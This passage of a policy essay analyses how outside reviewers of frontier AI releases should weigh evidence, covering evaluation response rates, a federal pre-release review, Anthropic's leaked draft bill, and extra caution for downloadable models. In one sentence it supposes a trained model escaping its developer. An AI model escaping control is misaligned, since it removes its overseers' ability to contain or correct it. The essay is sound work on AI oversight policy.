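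Bank supervisors can also let an activity continue under conditions, as they do when they raise a bank's capital multiplier. In February 2018, after a series of scandals at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. In the uplift example, the developer could release the model only to vetted customers during the five weeks it needs to repeat Trial B. A serious unanswered doubt is enough to justify a condition like that, provided the condition has an end date.

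Of the powers a reviewer could have, blocking a model does the most damage if the reviewer is wrong. US courts are similarly cautious about stopping an activity before a trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about Navy sonar exercises that could injure whales, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. That test would defeat nearly every attempt to block an AI model, because a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't likely, however large the expected loss. Legislators would do better to require strong evidence of what the model can do, but let the reviewer act on a small probability of disaster.

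In the margin model, a wrongful reversal does more harm when the reviewer has the power to block, but a missed error also does more harm when it could lead to catastrophe. A strong remedy such as the power to block therefore does not by itself justify a lenient standard.

### How companies respond to outside findings

Few outside findings about AI have had documented consequences. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identifies 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse, came from actual tests, concerned a named model or developer, and described something that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

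The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

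The 86% includes any flaw that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the people who found it, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. Some of the findings may also have been wrong, or about models that companies were already retiring. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from neglect, which is a good reason to require an answer.

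Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The easiest of these to introduce would be a requirement that companies reply publicly to each significant finding within a fixed time, either by describing the fix or by giving reasons for rejecting the finding. This requirement could take effect before anyone settles the right standard of review.

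### The voluntary federal review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

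The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. So formally, the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered, and the developer on whether to release them. The White House accord also leaves release to the developer, since its board committees cannot veto a launch.

Critics have attacked the review from both sides. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. Thirty days is short for a difficult judgment; METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about eleven weeks.

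The review has also been less voluntary in practice than on paper. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the process relied on government pressure for its first eight weeks, without published criteria or defined timelines. In that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered this ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

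The government decided to keep the framework for these reviews secret. In a September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, objected that secrecy weakens public accountability and disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. After Protect Democracy requested records and sued, the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these pages reveal the framework only "very partly."

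Secrecy has a reasonable defense, since detailed cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. But as De Mooy points out, export control rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. De Mooy would have every review end in one of five outcomes:

1. The developer proceeds.
2. The developer proceeds with conditions.
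3. The developer deploys the model to a limited group.
4. The government delays the release for a set time to get more evidence.
5. The government restricts the model under a named legal authority.

Officials would give written reasons for each outcome, and the developer could appeal to a different government authority. If the time ran out without a decision, the developer could release the model.

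These rules would fix most of what was wrong with the 19-day shutdown, but they don't include a standard of review. An official could still restrict a model over a small disagreement with its developer, as long as the official wrote the disagreement down and some statute allowed the restriction.

### Amodei's proposal and the leaked bill

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that Congress make outside review mandatory. His five principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and the pace of progress across the industry. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the passage most important for standards of review. The government could block a model's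 release, and even its training or internal use, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public." Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

The government would therefore have the final say, though courts would apply hard-look review if Congress gave the power to an agency in the usual way. The term "unacceptable" is as vague as "unreasonable risk", which New York removed from its law.

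*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture." Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a $1 million review costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 20% for one that earns $5 million. Congress could exempt small companies, but safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

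Others think the proposal does too little. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training more powerful models entirely. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic had taken a different approach in a draft bill that it circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to halt a model, which the court could do for 45 days. The threatened harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

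Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. This is de novo review of the regulator's judgment rather than the developer's. If the department's evidence and the developer's were equally convincing, the court would presumably refuse the order and the developer could release the model. De novo review can therefore protect a developer when the court is reviewing a regulator's objection to the model.

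The draft would also require the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves and the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

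The 19-day shutdown gives Anthropic a reason to want a judge between itself and the government. But a judge could protect the company from arbitrary orders while giving some weight to the department's technical findings. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the wording on state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law, partly because the company was still working out how to write its newest ideas into a bill.

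### Releases that a developer can't undo

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if a reviewer turns out to be right. If it has published the model for download, it can't recall the copies. Suppose a dispute takes 45 days to settle, and that holding the model back costs the developer and its users $10 million a day, or $450 million in total. If the reviewer is right, the model creates a 1 in 50,000 chance each day of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Suppose also that people would keep using downloaded copies for three years.

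| | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Days of danger if the reviewer is right | 45 | 1,095 |
| Expected loss if the reviewer is right | $0.9 billion | About $22 billion |
| Hold the release if the chance that the reviewer is right is above | 50% | 2% |

The evidence and the model are the same in both columns. The reviewer should hold the hosted release only if the developer is probably wrong, but a modest doubt is enough to hold the downloadable one. The example assumes that 45 days is long enough to find the right answer and that withdrawing the hosted model ends the danger, though an attacker may already have learned what they needed by then.

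*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with safety margins and having independent bodies help decide where the thresholds lie. The example suggests a wider safety margin for steps that a developer can't undo. A small change to a hosted model that is far from any threshold might need only a procedural check. Training a more powerful model is harder to classify, because the developer can stop the training run and delete the result, but that doesn't undo the step if someone has stolen a copy or the model has escaped.

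Developers can also make a release more reversible. A company might give a model to 1,000 vetted customers for a month, then offer it to everyone through its own service, and only later publish it for download. It could reasonably expect lighter review of the early stages, and the reviewer would have evidence from real use before the last stage.

If the reviewer and the developer still disagree when time runs out, the default rule determines who bears the burden. De Mooy's default of release protects developers from an agency that never makes up its mind, but an understaffed agency could lose a serious objection just by being slow. A developer could also use up the time by delivering documents late, so the clock should start only when the reviewer has the full record. For a downloadable model, the default should be to wait, with a quick appeal so that the agency can't block release forever.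 A developer can survive a delay of this length. Anthropic recently put off training its next model for six weeks, nearly as long as the 45-day halt in its draft bill.

US courts usually require a private party who wins a temporary injunction to post a bond, which can compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong. The federal government is exempt, so if it wrongly halted a model, the developer and its customers would normally bear the loss. Third parties who face the risk while a disputed model stays on sale have no bond to protect them either. Congress could make a developer that releases a model during an unresolved dispute liable for any harm from the disputed risk, even if the developer had been careful. That might work for ordinary damage, but a developer worth $500 billion couldn't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.
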